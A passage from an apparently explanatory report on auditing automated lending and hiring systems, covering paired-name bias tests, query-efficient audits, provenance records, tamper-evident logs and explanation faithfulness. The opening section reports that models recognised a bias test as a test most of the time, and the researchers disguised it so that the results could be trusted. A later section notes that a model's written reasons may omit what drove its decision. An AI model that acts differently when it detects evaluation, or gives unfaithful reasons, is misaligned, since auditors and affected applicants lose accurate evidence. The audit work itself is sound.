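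When the models ranked four copies of the same application under different names, they ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect how similar the copies were. The ties could also mean that the models were unbiased, or that they had identified the request as a test. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

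Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level. The models then labelled it a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant racial gap. A tester can do the same with any system that might detect an obvious pair.

The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. The first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places on average. In Roy's experiment, by contrast, models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. A tester who always put the white-sounding name first could mistake either effect for racial bias, so the order needs to vary.

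A mistake in one of the researchers' own extra tests shows how easily this can happen. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, until they noticed that the Black and white names were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was only 0.01 points.

### Auditing with fewer queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or work within a daily limit, so tens of thousands of requests could be impractical. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose more informative queries. The method needs a set of texts whose correct answers and groups are known, and it compares groups instead of pairs. It measures how much the groups differ in how often the model ranks a positive example above a negative one.

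The method, BAFA, trains two small models to imitate the audited model's answers so far, one as unfair as those answers allow and the other as fair. Their results give a range for the true gap. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the two small models disagree most, and repeats the process as the range narrows.

BAFA needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap for a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's occupations from their biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The advantage was smaller with a tolerance of 0.05, at 148 queries instead of 212. The researchers counted queries until the average error was small enough, which they could tell only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely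 on the range and might need more queries.

None of these five studies tested a complete product in use.

| Study | What it tested | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues | Software that summarises and ranks CVs | Recruiters and any deployed product |
| Barach | One model trained for the study | All other parts of a hiring system |
| Roy and colleagues | Language models with screening rules and user permissions | Extraction of data from CVs, recruiters and hiring outcomes |
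| Vohra and Ravikiran | Language models with short instructions | Surrounding software and staff |
| Hartmann and colleagues | A hate-speech detector and a general language model | Surrounding software and staff |

### What a name signals

Names carry information about social class as well as race. If the white-sounding names in a test are typical of wealthy families and the Black-sounding names are typical of poor families, a flip in the decision could be a response to class. For a lender, the flip would still be a fault, because an applicant's name should not affect the decision for either reason. Whether the software responded to race or class matters more for a legal claim of racial discrimination, or for deciding what to repair.

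To separate the effect of race from that of class, a tester can choose names that people associate with different races but the same class. The tester can also include pairs of names that suggest the same race but different classes. If the software's output changes just as often within those pairs, class is the more likely explanation. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one of them. Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and sex, which they acknowledge is too few to say much about individual names.

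Names can also be too weak a signal of race. A model may ignore them but respond to a dialect, a photograph or membership of a Black students' society. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models recognised race from the names, so their results do not rule this out.

### Applicants who could not exist

Changing a single field can create an impossible person. A tester might change a 60-year-old's age to 22 but leave her 35 years of work experience unchanged. If the decision then changes, the lender may learn nothing about how it treats real people.

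Testers can also change the fields related to the protected attribute. Chen and colleagues distinguish causal fairness, tested by changing only the protected attribute, from counterfactual fairness, tested by also changing whatever that attribute would have affected. Testing counterfactual fairness is more realistic but requires assumptions that nobody can fully check. For example, a tester would have to decide how many years of work experience a mother would have had if she had been a man.

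A simpler approach is to start with real past applications and remove any pair that changing the attribute makes impossible. Themis can work from a set of applications chosen by the user, but Galhotra and colleagues warn that restricting a test to realistic inputs may hide discrimination. An unusual applicant could still apply in future. It seems best to estimate the flip rate from realistic pairs and use the less realistic ones only to look for faults.

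### Proxies and unequal outcomes

The most serious objection is that a system can pass every paired test and still treat groups very differently. In the earlier city example, changing an applicant's ethnicity would flip no decisions, but the impact ratio was 0.72.

Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap in approval rates can never exceed the share of flips if every combination of the other details is equally common in each group. The applicants that Themis invents at random meet this condition, but real groups with different incomes and addresses do not, so the gap between them can exceed the share of flips.

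In Barach's results, replacing every flipped decision with the result of the second scoring raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Education and working hours, which are correlated with sex, stayed the same. Much of the improvement came from fewer men advancing. The published figures imply that the share of men who advanced fell from about 18% to 8%, while the share of women rose from 1.4% to under 4%.

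A tester can extend the paired test by changing the proxies as well. In the city example, moving southern applicants to the north would raise their approval rate from 40% to 70%, showing how much the model relies on the area. But changing an applicant's income would also change many decisions, and few people would call that a fault. So the tester would still need a list of justified inputs, like the one Ramadan and colleagues propose.

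Running a group comparison alongside the paired test at least narrows down the possible causes of a disparity. If the impact ratio is 0.72 and changing ethnicity alters no decisions, the lender should look at inputs such as the area and consider whether it can justify using them.

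## Testing whether a decision can be traced to its data, code and model

Even if a lender has an answer to every question in its provenance requirement, the answers may be wrong, or someone may have changed the records since. A tester therefore has to check that the answers are correct and that the records haven't been changed.

### The record of one loan decision

Parts of a loan system often come from different companies, so it helps if they record provenance in a shared format, such as PROV, published by the web standards body W3C. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the format's three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running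 software.

An entity in PROV has some fixed aspects, so one thing that changes can be recorded as several entities. For example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities. Similarly, an approval threshold of 0.65 in March and the 0.70 that replaced it in April are two entities. A record that mentions only "the approval threshold" does not identify which value applied.

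Suppose the lender buys its scoring model from a vendor. The record for the refused applicant might look like this:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | None | Her answers, 3 March, 10:02 | Applicant |
| Income check | Answers; minimum income in force | Pass | Lender's software |
| Credit lookup | Name, date of birth, address | Credit response | Credit data company |
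| Scoring | Answers; credit response; model version 3.2 | Score of 0.62 | Model vendor |
| Threshold check | Score; threshold of 0.65 | Provisional refusal | Lender's software |
| Review | Provisional refusal; officer's screen | Final refusal | Loan officer |
| Notice | Final refusal; list of reasons | Notice | Lender's software |

PROV has seven core relations to connect the entries.

| Relation | Example from the loan record |
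|---|---|
| Usage | Scoring used the credit response |
| Generation | Scoring produced the score |
| Communication | The threshold check used something that scoring produced |
| Derivation | The credit response influenced the score |
| Attribution | A named manager is responsible for the threshold |
| Association | The loan officer is responsible for the review |
| Delegation | The officer acted for the lender, which keeps some responsibility |

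Using an input does not prove that the result was derived from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, if the loan officer opened a payslip before confirming the refusal, the record can show that she opened it but not that it influenced her. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation, so a tester should be suspicious of software that automatically marks every input as an influence.

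An association can also specify a plan, meaning the steps the agent intended to follow. If the lender's policy requires a second signature for every override, a tester can compare the recorded steps with that policy.

### What model-tracking tools leave out

Many teams already use tools that record how they trained a model. MLflow logs the settings, results and files of each training run. DVC (Data Version Control) keeps versions of datasets alongside the code, so a data scientist can retrieve the data used to train an old model. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, which has logging functions similar to MLflow's but writes its records in PROV form. yProv4ML stores model versions, source code, training settings, and measurements such as errors and energy use. Padovani and colleagues want people to be able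 to rerun an experiment from one shared file, but say this is not yet possible.

In the loan record, this information would explain only where model version 3.2 came from. The lender also has to store several things with each decision:

- **The credit response.** The credit data company updates its files, so the same request a month later may return different data. The lender needs the response as it arrived.
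- **The threshold in force.** If the manager overwrites a setting, the old value disappears, so the system should copy the value into every decision.
- **The vendor's model version.** A lender may call the model by a name that stays the same when the vendor updates it. Each score should come back with a version number.
- **The officer's action.** The system should record a confirmation as well as an override. Otherwise, a lost override record looks the same as a case where the officer changed nothing.

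Few developers seem to log this much. The review by Nirujan and colleagues describes a study of 85 open-source projects that used libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged training results and settings, and rarely fairness measures or results for subgroups. Another study in the review, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than checks after deployment. Tracking tools help developers immediately, while a decision record may help somebody else years later.

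### Recovering past decisions

The simplest test starts with a random sample of notices. For each one, the tester does the following:

1. Follow the relations backwards from the notice until they reach things that came from outside, such as the applicant's answers and the credit response.
2. Retrieve each entity itself. A stored name or number is not enough if the file behind it has gone.
3. Compare some entities with an independent copy, such as the credit data company's own log of what it sent.

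The system passes only if the tester recovers every input for every notice in the sample and the independent copies match.

A program can run a weaker check on all decisions, confirming that every entity an activity used either has a recorded activity that produced it or is labelled as external. This finds broken links quickly but doesn't show whether a field contains anything useful, so the lender still needs the sample.

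### Replaying decisions

Replay can expose errors that the recovery test would miss, such as a wrong model version, because the replayed score will usually differ from the stored one.

The tester loads the recorded versions of the rules, model and threshold into a separate copy of the system, enters the stored answers, and compares the result of each step with the record. A stand-in for the credit feed has to return the stored response, because the live feed would return the applicant's current file and the request might count as another credit check against them.

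Some steps use more than the applicant's own data. Suppose she left her length of employment blank, and the system filled in the typical value among recent applicants. Belhajjame and colleagues call such steps contextual because they depend on a whole dataset. Their method keeps each contextual step's input dataset so that it can recompute the result. If a lender stored only the filled-in value, it could replay the score but not check that the value was right.

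The pass criterion depends on the component.

| Component | Replay passes if |
|---|---|
| Income rule and threshold | The result is identical |
| Scoring model | The score is within 0.0001 and the provisional decision is the same |
| Loan officer | Not replayed; the tester enters the stored decision |
| Notice | The reasons are identical |

The scoring model's scores need a tolerance because different processors can round long calculations slightly differently. The figure of 0.0001 is only an example. The provisional decision must also match, because two scores within the tolerance can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

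Other components vary much more, such as a language model that reads bank statements and answers yes or no to whether an applicant's income is regular. Requiring an exact match would fail a system that had not changed, but ignoring mismatches would make the test useless. One solution is to replay each decision twice, which gives three answers including the original. If they disagree, exactly one differs from the other two. When nothing has changed, the differing answer should be the original about a third of the time.

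If the answers disagree for 30 of 500 decisions and nothing has changed, the original should be the odd one out in about ten of the 30. If it is the odd one out in 20, the tester should conclude that something has changed, such as the model or its instructions, because a result this extreme would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 tests.

This method tests a batch of decisions and can't confirm any single answer. To check one disputed refusal, the tester has to accept the language model's stored answer and replay only the steps that followed.

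### Detecting an altered record

After a complaint, someone might change a stored threshold to make a refusal look correct. Hashes can reveal such a change. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

AuditWeave (Nakrani, 2026) is a small Python library that uses hashes to link records of events in order. The events are of six kinds: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. In the loan system, the credit response would be a source, the score an inference, and the officer's confirmation an attestation. Each event contains the hash of the event before it. If someone edits an event, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they also correct that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in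 the next event.

The tester copies the records several times, leaves one copy intact, damages each of the others in a different way, and runs the verification program on all of them. The system passes if the program detects and locates the damage in every damaged copy and accepts the intact one. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and forged events in 500 trials each, and AuditWeave detected all 2,000 changes. The design more or less guarantees this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

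A tester should add two harder cases. In one, an administrator changes an event and recalculates every later hash. In the other, somebody removes the newest events from a simple hash chain. Both leave a consistent chain, so the lender can detect them only by keeping the latest hash where the administrator can't alter it, such as with an outside timestamping service. Nakrani acknowledges the risk of recalculated hashes and leaves outside storage for future work. AuditWeave also doesn't yet let reviewers sign their attestations cryptographically, so its records alone can't prove that the named loan officer made a given entry.

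AuditWeave records and verifies events quickly. It took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to an ordinary list, and 1.21 seconds to verify 100,000 events. A slower storage system would add to these times, but a lender that makes a few thousand decisions a day would hardly notice them.

### A Merkle tree with four records

A Merkle tree summarises many records in one hash, which the lender can publish or give to an outsider. Take four records: the application (R₁), the credit response (R₂), the score and threshold (R₃), and the officer's decision (R₄). With H as the hash function, the lender hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

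h₁ = H(R₁), h₂ = H(R₂), h₃ = H(R₃), h₄ = H(R₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Changing the threshold in R₃ changes h₃, h₃₄ and the root, so the new root does not match the published one.

The lender can also prove that R₃ is genuine without revealing the other records, by giving an auditor R₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor calculates h₃ from R₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published root. With about a million records, the auditor would need only 20 hashes besides the record being checked.

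Hashes do not always hide short records. If R₄ contains only "approved" or "refused", anyone with h₄ can hash both words and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

### FG-Trac and the cost of tracing training data

A Merkle tree is also part of FG-Trac, a system that records how a model uses each training example. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, designed it to keep five logs:

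- a coded identifier for each person
- whether the person's data served for training or testing
- how much attention the model gave to each type of data, such as brain scans or written details
- how much each training example contributed to particular predictions
- the times, model versions and main events of training

FG-Trac stores the root of the Merkle tree on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly rewrite. When an authorised person asks about an identifier, FG-Trac retrieves the logs for it, recalculates the root and releases the logs only if the result matches the root on the blockchain.

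To measure contributions, FG-Trac compares the directions in which two examples would push the numbers inside the model. If g(i, c) is the push from example i at a saved point c in training, the contribution of example j to the prediction for i is

Σ g(i, c) · g(j, c)

where the sum runs over the saved points. A positive result means that training on j supported the prediction for i. In a test with pictures, one image of a deer had contributions of up to 12.14 to the predictions for other deer and about −1.6 for unrelated animals.

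The researchers tried FG-Trac on one set of pictures and two sets of brain scans.

| Data | Time for one pass through the training data | Time for predictions | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 pictures | 9.31 s, rising to 9.47 s | Not reported | 1.2 GB |
| Scans of 871 people (autism) | 0.53 s, rising to 1.31 s | 0.235 s, rising to 0.237 s | 1.1 GB |
| Scans of 582 people (ADHD) | 0.28 s, rising to 0.83 s | 0.113 s, no change | 0.5 GB |

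FG-Trac barely changed accuracy. Training on the brain scans took two to three times as long, which a lender that retrains its model once a month could probably accept. Predictions took almost no extra time because FG-Trac wrote no logs during prediction. Loan decisions happen at that stage, so a lender would need another tool to record them.

FG-Trac hashes each person's original identifier to make the coded one. If a lender used eight-digit customer numbers, an ordinary computer could hash all 100 million possible numbers and match the results to customers. Chen and colleagues also do not protect against an operator who turns off logging before FG-Trac commits the records to the blockchain.

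### Noticing a missing record

Hashes protect only what the system recorded. If a software update accidentally removes the line of code that logs overrides, every stored record will still pass verification.

To test for this, a programmer disables one logging call at a time in a copy of the system. After each change, the tester submits a few applications that together pass through every part of the system. The test passes if an alert identifies the missing record within a set time, such as one day, or if the system refuses to send the notice. Refusing to send notices is safer for the records, but a fault in the logging software could then stop all lending.

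The monitoring program needs something to compare the log with, such as the records expected for each notice. These depend on the application's route through the system. An application refused by the income rule, for example, should have no credit response. Counts from outside the lender are better evidence. If 1,000 people apply and 120 fail the income rule, the log should contain 880 credit responses. If the log contains 871 but the credit data company's invoice lists 880 requests, nine records are missing.

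### From a faulty data source to the people affected

Suppose the credit data company admits that its feed reported paid-off loans as missed payments for one afternoon. The lender now has to trace its records forwards, from the faulty responses to every decision that used them.

A tester can rehearse this by choosing 50 stored credit responses, noting which decisions used them, and asking staff to list the decisions that would be affected if those responses were faulty. The list should include every affected decision and no others. Omitting a decision is worse than including an unaffected one, because the person concerned would never get a correction. The sample should include a response that was used for two applications and some that later became training data. If faulty responses were used to train a new version of the model, the list should include every decision made with that version.

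The list shows who might have been affected, but a faulty response doesn't necessarily change the outcome. The lender can check by replaying the decisions with corrected responses. If replaying 400 decisions turns 31 provisional refusals into approvals, the lender should contact those 31 people first. It also has to review by hand the cases where a loan officer relied on the wrong information.

Belhajjame and colleagues describe ways to search records of data preparation in both directions. One search starts from a single result, finds the source records behind it, and then finds everything else that came from those records. A lender could use this search after an applicant complained about an error in her credit file. The method is designed for developers who are still building a program and keeps its index in memory, so a lender would have to store the same links permanently.

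### Agents that choose their own steps

Records are harder to design for an agent built on a language model, because nobody knows in advance which steps it will take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes "decision–action lineage", a chain that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effects. It includes an entry for each handoff between agents.

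These entries matter when information is lost between agents. Suppose one agent summarises an applicant's bank statements and another recommends a decision. If the summary omits the applicant's second job, the lender can find the mistake only if it kept both the statements and the summary.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed audit trails covering a language model's life cycle, and Nakrani extended the idea to tables of data. According to Nakrani's comparison of tools, LangSmith, which developers use to observe applications built on language models, records the documents a model retrieved but does not offer tamper-evident storage.

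Replaying an agent's whole run often fails because the agent may request a document that it did not request the first time, and the log has no reply to return. A tester can instead replay each step separately with its stored inputs. To check that the log is complete, the tester can compare the agent's list of requests with the logs of the services that received them.

### The AI Act and the draft logging standards

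Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to be able to log events automatically while they operate. Two standards in preparation would supply the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, covers common logging capabilities and a model for the information to record, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. prEN 18229-1, the European standard, refers to the international one and connects it to the Act.

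The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups logged events by purpose. Some help analyse hazardous situations or reveal a substantial change to the system. Others help the provider monitor the system after release, or the deployer monitor it in use. The draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service. Its table of contents has a separate heading for the people who review results, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A supplier's standard logs may therefore not include overrides by a lender's officers.

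Neither standard was final in June, when the standards specialist Smith (2026) described them in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) says the consultation ends on 20 August. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The draft does not give companies this presumption and may still change. But a lender that waits for the final text before storing thresholds and credit responses will be unable to recover those it did not store.

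### Accurate copies of false statements

A record can pass every tampering test and still be false. The applicant may have entered the wrong income, or the credit data company may have matched her to someone else's file. A data supplier may have falsely claimed that people consented to the use of their data. Hashes show only that a statement has not changed since the system stored it, and AuditWeave explicitly assumes honest recording.

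Replaying the decision doesn't reveal a false income either, because the same input produces the same score. The tester has to compare the record with evidence from outside the system, such as a payslip or the supplier's consent forms. This takes time, so a lender might do it for a small random sample and for disputed decisions.

The lender may also be unable to replay a decision if the vendor runs the scoring model on its own computers, because the vendor can change or withdraw a version without the lender's agreement. The lender would still have the old score but could no longer check how the model produced it. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes and keep old versions for as long as applicants can challenge decisions. If the vendor is small, the lender might also want an independent company to hold a copy of the model in case the vendor closes.

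### When the lender has to delete data

Replaying a decision requires the lender to keep personal data that privacy law often tells it to delete. The deletion condition in Article 4a, for instance, can make it impossible to rerun a test for ethnic bias on the original data. A lender that erases a former applicant's answers and credit response can no longer replay the decision about her.

The rest of a well-designed record can still be checked after the deletion. In the four-record Merkle tree, the lender could delete the credit response R₂ but keep its hash h₂, and the other three records would still match the published root. This works only if the personal data are stored outside the permanent ledger. The lender should also delete the random number it added to R₂, since someone could otherwise guess the contents and check them against the hash. It would also need legal advice on whether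 it may keep the hash.

If the lender erases one borrower's file from the training data and retrains the model, the new model may give slightly different scores. The lender therefore has to keep the original model to replay old decisions, but a court or regulator might object if that model still contains information about the borrower.

A tester can check the procedure by deleting an invented applicant's data. No copies should remain in logs or backups after the deadline, the other records should still pass verification, and the system should report a deliberate deletion instead of tampering. The lender can also replay a random sample of decisions each month, before their deletion dates, and keep only the totals. Those totals would show how reliable its records were, but they would not help an applicant who challenged her refusal after the lender deleted her data.

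## Testing whether an explanation is true to the decision and useful

A lender can keep a complete and accurate record of a refusal and still send the applicant the wrong reasons. The notice usually comes from separate software that selects a few factors from the record and turns them into sentences, and it can select the wrong ones. An explanation is faithful if the factors it gives are the ones that determined the outcome. Testers have to check this by changing those factors and seeing whether the result changes, and they have to try the explanation on people to find out whether it is useful.

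### Five ways to explain a refusal

The applicant whose score fell just short had 62 points against a threshold of 65. If the scoring model is simple enough to read, the model itself is the explanation. It might add 18 points for her payment history, 20 for her length of employment and 24 for her level of debt. Anyone can check the sum and see that she needed three more points.

Many models are harder to read because the effect of one input depends on the others. Feature attribution divides the difference between her score and a baseline among the inputs. SHAP, a well-known tool, does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a more complicated model also gives her 62 points and gives a typical applicant 74. If the typical applicant had her payment history, the score would be 66. With her employment history instead, it would be 72, and with both it would be 62. Her payment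 history lowers the score by 8 points if the tool changes it first and by 10 if it changes it second, an average of 9. Her employment history lowers it by 2 points if changed first and by 4 if changed second, an average of 3. The two averages add up to the difference of 12 points.

A local surrogate is a simple formula that approximates the model near one case. The tool LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's application, scores each copy with the real model, and fits a formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that each missed payment lowers this person's score by 4 points, but it could be wrong for someone with a very different income.

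A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, she would have scored 66 and received a provisional approval if she had missed one fewer payment.

The lender could also give her file to a language model and have it write the reason, such as "Your recent missed payments suggest that you are struggling with your current debts." The language model did not calculate the score, so this reason could sound convincing even if missed payments had played no part. Even when a language model makes the decision itself, its written reasons may leave out something that influenced the decision.

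### Reasons drawn from a score that played no part

These methods usually explain a model, so they fail when another component made the decision. Suppose the income rule refuses a man before the scoring model runs. The notice software needs a score, so it runs the model anyway, and SHAP shows that his short employment history lowered his score the most. His notice gives employment as the main reason. This explains the score correctly, but the income rule could still refuse him after ten years in the same job at the same pay.

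The definitions by Leue and colleagues allow for this problem, since the system that gives an explanation can differ from the system it explains. A lender therefore has to specify that its notice software should explain the whole decision, not only the score.

In the US, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, sets out where a lender's reasons for an adverse credit decision must come from when the lender combines scoring with human judgement.

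| What happened | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| A rule refused the application automatically | The specific factor that triggered the rule |
| The score was too low | Factors that the model scored |
| The score was high enough, but an officer refused | Factors the officer reviewed, even if the model also scored them |
| The score fell in a middle band, and an officer then refused | Both the score and the officer's review |

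The reasons for refusing the applicant with 62 points are harder to identify, because an officer read the provisional refusal and did not change it. If the officer only confirmed the refusal, the reasons should come from the score, but if the officer reassessed her file, they should probably come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The lender can tell which happened only if its records show what the officer did.

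The credit data company may supply a list of factors that lowered the credit score it calculated. A lender that copies those factors into the notice makes a similar mistake, because under the commentary they do not satisfy the requirement to give the lender's own reasons.

### Four tests and their pass criteria

An explanation can pass one of the following tests and fail the others, so each test needs its own measure. The percentages are examples that a lender would have to justify.

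| Test | Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of refusals whose reasons come from the component that refused | 100% on every route through the system |
| Faithfulness | Share of refusals in which changing the cited factors moves the result more than changing the same number of uncited ones | At least 95% |
| Stability | Share of repeated applications that receive the same reasons | 100% for exact copies, 95% for copies with trivial changes |
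| Usefulness | Difference in correct predictions between people who see the explanation and people who do not | The whole 95% confidence interval is above zero |

The tester tests every route with invented applicants: one with too little income, one with a low score, one whom an officer refuses despite a good score, and one for whom the credit data company has no file. The tester then compares each notice with the stored record. The tester should also check real notices, taking a separate random sample for each route so that rarer routes are not missed.

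### Changing the cited factor

To test faithfulness, the tester replaces a cited factor with a reference value, such as the typical value among all applicants, and reruns the system with a stand-in for the credit feed. In the SHAP example, giving the applicant a typical payment history raises her score from 62 to 72, and giving her a typical employment history raises it to 66. Either change would get her past the threshold. A notice that cited only her employment history would fail the test because, although employment history did affect her score, payment history affected it more.

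Correcting the problem given as the reason will not always change the decision, even when the reason is true. An applicant with 30 points may have several serious problems, and fixing one would still leave her below 65. If the income rule and the model would both refuse someone, raising his income above the minimum gets him past the rule, but the model then refuses him. Low income was still the true reason for the first refusal. The tester should therefore check the output of the component that refused, which is either the rule's pass or fail or the model's score, and record separately whether the final decision changed.

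The distance to the threshold still matters when a tester wants to know which factors altered decisions. Barach, whose paired tests on census data used a simple model in place of hiring software, first tried to find the altered decisions from attributions alone. He ranked decisions by the share of each candidate's total attribution that came from sex, race and age. The probability that an altered decision ranked above an unaltered one was 0.265, worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking. A candidate far below the threshold can have a high share without being close to a different result.

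Ranking candidates by how much the paired test changed their scores gave 0.963, but the same test had also determined which decisions counted as altered. It is more useful to know that the first measure failed, because a lender could easily make the same mistake with SHAP.

Barach's tool also produces a written explanation for each candidate. It fits a linear formula to the system's scores and reports how much each protected attribute contributes to the formula. The explanation describes the formula exactly, but it describes the real scorer accurately only where the formula fits well. A tester can check the fit by changing one attribute at a time, rescoring the candidate, and comparing the actual change in score with the change the formula predicts.

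### Repeating the explanation

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so running it twice on the same application can produce different reasons. An applicant who received two different explanations for one refusal would have good reason to distrust both. A lender can make the output repeatable by fixing the random seed, but this doesn't make it more accurate.

The tester should therefore also submit copies with trivial changes, such as a slightly higher income, and keep the pairs that get the same decision and nearly the same score. Some differences in the reasons are legitimate. If payment history lowers the score by 6.1 points and debt lowers it by 6.0, a tiny change can reverse their order. The tester can avoid most of these false alarms by treating two notices as the same if they list the same reasons in any order.

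Stability is the easiest of the four tests to pass with a bad explanation. For example, a system that cited length of employment in every notice would score 100% on it.

### Trying explanations on people

To test whether an explanation is useful, the tester recruits people who have never worked in lending. Half of them see an application and a notice with reasons, and the other half see the same application and a notice without reasons. Everyone then predicts whether the system would approve an altered version of the application. Alternatively, participants suggest a change they think would lead to approval, and the tester runs the system on the changed application to check.

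Suppose there are 200 people in each group, and 60% of those given the reasons predict correctly, compared with 45% of those not given them. The improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25, so the explanation passes. With the same percentages but only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −4 to 34 and the result would be inconclusive.

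*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports a test of this kind. LIME made people about 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting the output of a model that estimated income from a table of personal details, but it brought no clear improvement for a model that classified film reviews. A method that helps with one kind of data may therefore not help with another.

Loan officers need a different test, because their task is to notice when the system is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too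 much information to take in. A lender that tested only whether officers could predict the system's output could therefore give them a screen that made them worse at catching its errors.

People also tend to accept a recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a CV-screening experiment in which 528 people worked with simulated language models biased toward candidates of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests that officers will seldom challenge a reason unless something on the screen prompts them to.

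The tester can plant errors in some applications, such as a repaid loan recorded as a default, and count how many the officers catch with and without the explanation panel. A reasonable criterion is that officers catch at least 80% of the errors with the panel, and no fewer than without it.

### Verifying interpretability from stored records

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to verify interpretability by checking files. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*. They use "interpretability" in an unusual sense, in which interpretability methods help people understand patterns in the data, while explainability methods show how the model works. Leue and colleagues define interpretability more broadly, as a system's ability to provide meaning in terms a person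 can understand.

Vonderhaar's team starts from the problem that nobody can measure "the model shall be interpretable" directly. They break it down into a chain of requirements:

1. The development process gives users interpretations of the model's predictions.
2. For that purpose, people can trace everything the process produces.
3. To make this tracing possible, the process saves provenance.
4. The saved provenance includes the training data, the test data, the preparation steps and the model's formula.

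The last requirement is testable because each item is either in the records or missing. If all the items are there, Vonderhaar and colleagues also treat the requirements above this one as verified.

They tried this first on linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The example came from Kaggle and had one input. They saved the data, steps and formula with yProv4ML, the provenance tool described earlier, and then rebuilt the line in Microsoft Excel from the records. They removed the blank entries, standardised the input, and had Excel calculate the line. Standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For a standardised input z and an outcome y, the line is

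predicted y = average y + b × z, where b = Σ(z × y) ÷ Σz²

The Excel line matched the original. Comparing the lines is a stronger check than looking for files, because leaving out a preparation step would probably have changed the line.

The model in the second experiment used details such as age, education and weekly working hours to classify people as having a high income or not. Vonderhaar's team could not rebuild this model by hand. They used DiCE, a tool that generates several counterfactuals for each case, and required the process to save the counterfactuals and the list of chosen inputs along with the data. Developers could then use the counterfactuals to map which combinations of inputs lead to which prediction.

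If a lender used this method and the preparation steps were missing, the test would correctly fail, because nobody could rebuild the model's line. A pass would mean much less, because the lender could save the training data, test data, preparation steps and all billion parameters of a neural network, and still no loan officer could follow it.

A saved counterfactual can be false. Suppose the lender saved the statement "one missed payment fewer would have led to approval" and then raised its threshold from 65 points to 70. With one missed payment fewer, the applicant would have 66 points and still be below the threshold. Vonderhaar and colleagues do not report rerunning the saved counterfactuals or testing whether users understood them. A lender could run every saved counterfactual through the current system and require all of them to produce the promised result, then use the prediction test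 to find out whether people can apply them.

Vonderhaar's team also claims, more narrowly, that their method confirms a system *can* be interpreted because the necessary data exist. The experiments support this for simple models. But the records, like those of other model-tracking tools, cover only how developers built the model. The tools are also incomplete. yProv4ML had no proper place for preparation steps, so the researchers had to store them as model parameters, which they acknowledge is wrong. They plan to build a better tool and to study explainability separately.

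### When attribution methods disagree

Different explanation methods can choose different factors, so records do not determine which ones to cite. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-one had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work, and there was no agreed way to choose between them.

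Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing reasons for a low score. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either among people who scored at or slightly above the threshold or among all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the threshold | Average of all applicants |
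|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 18 | 24 | 27 |
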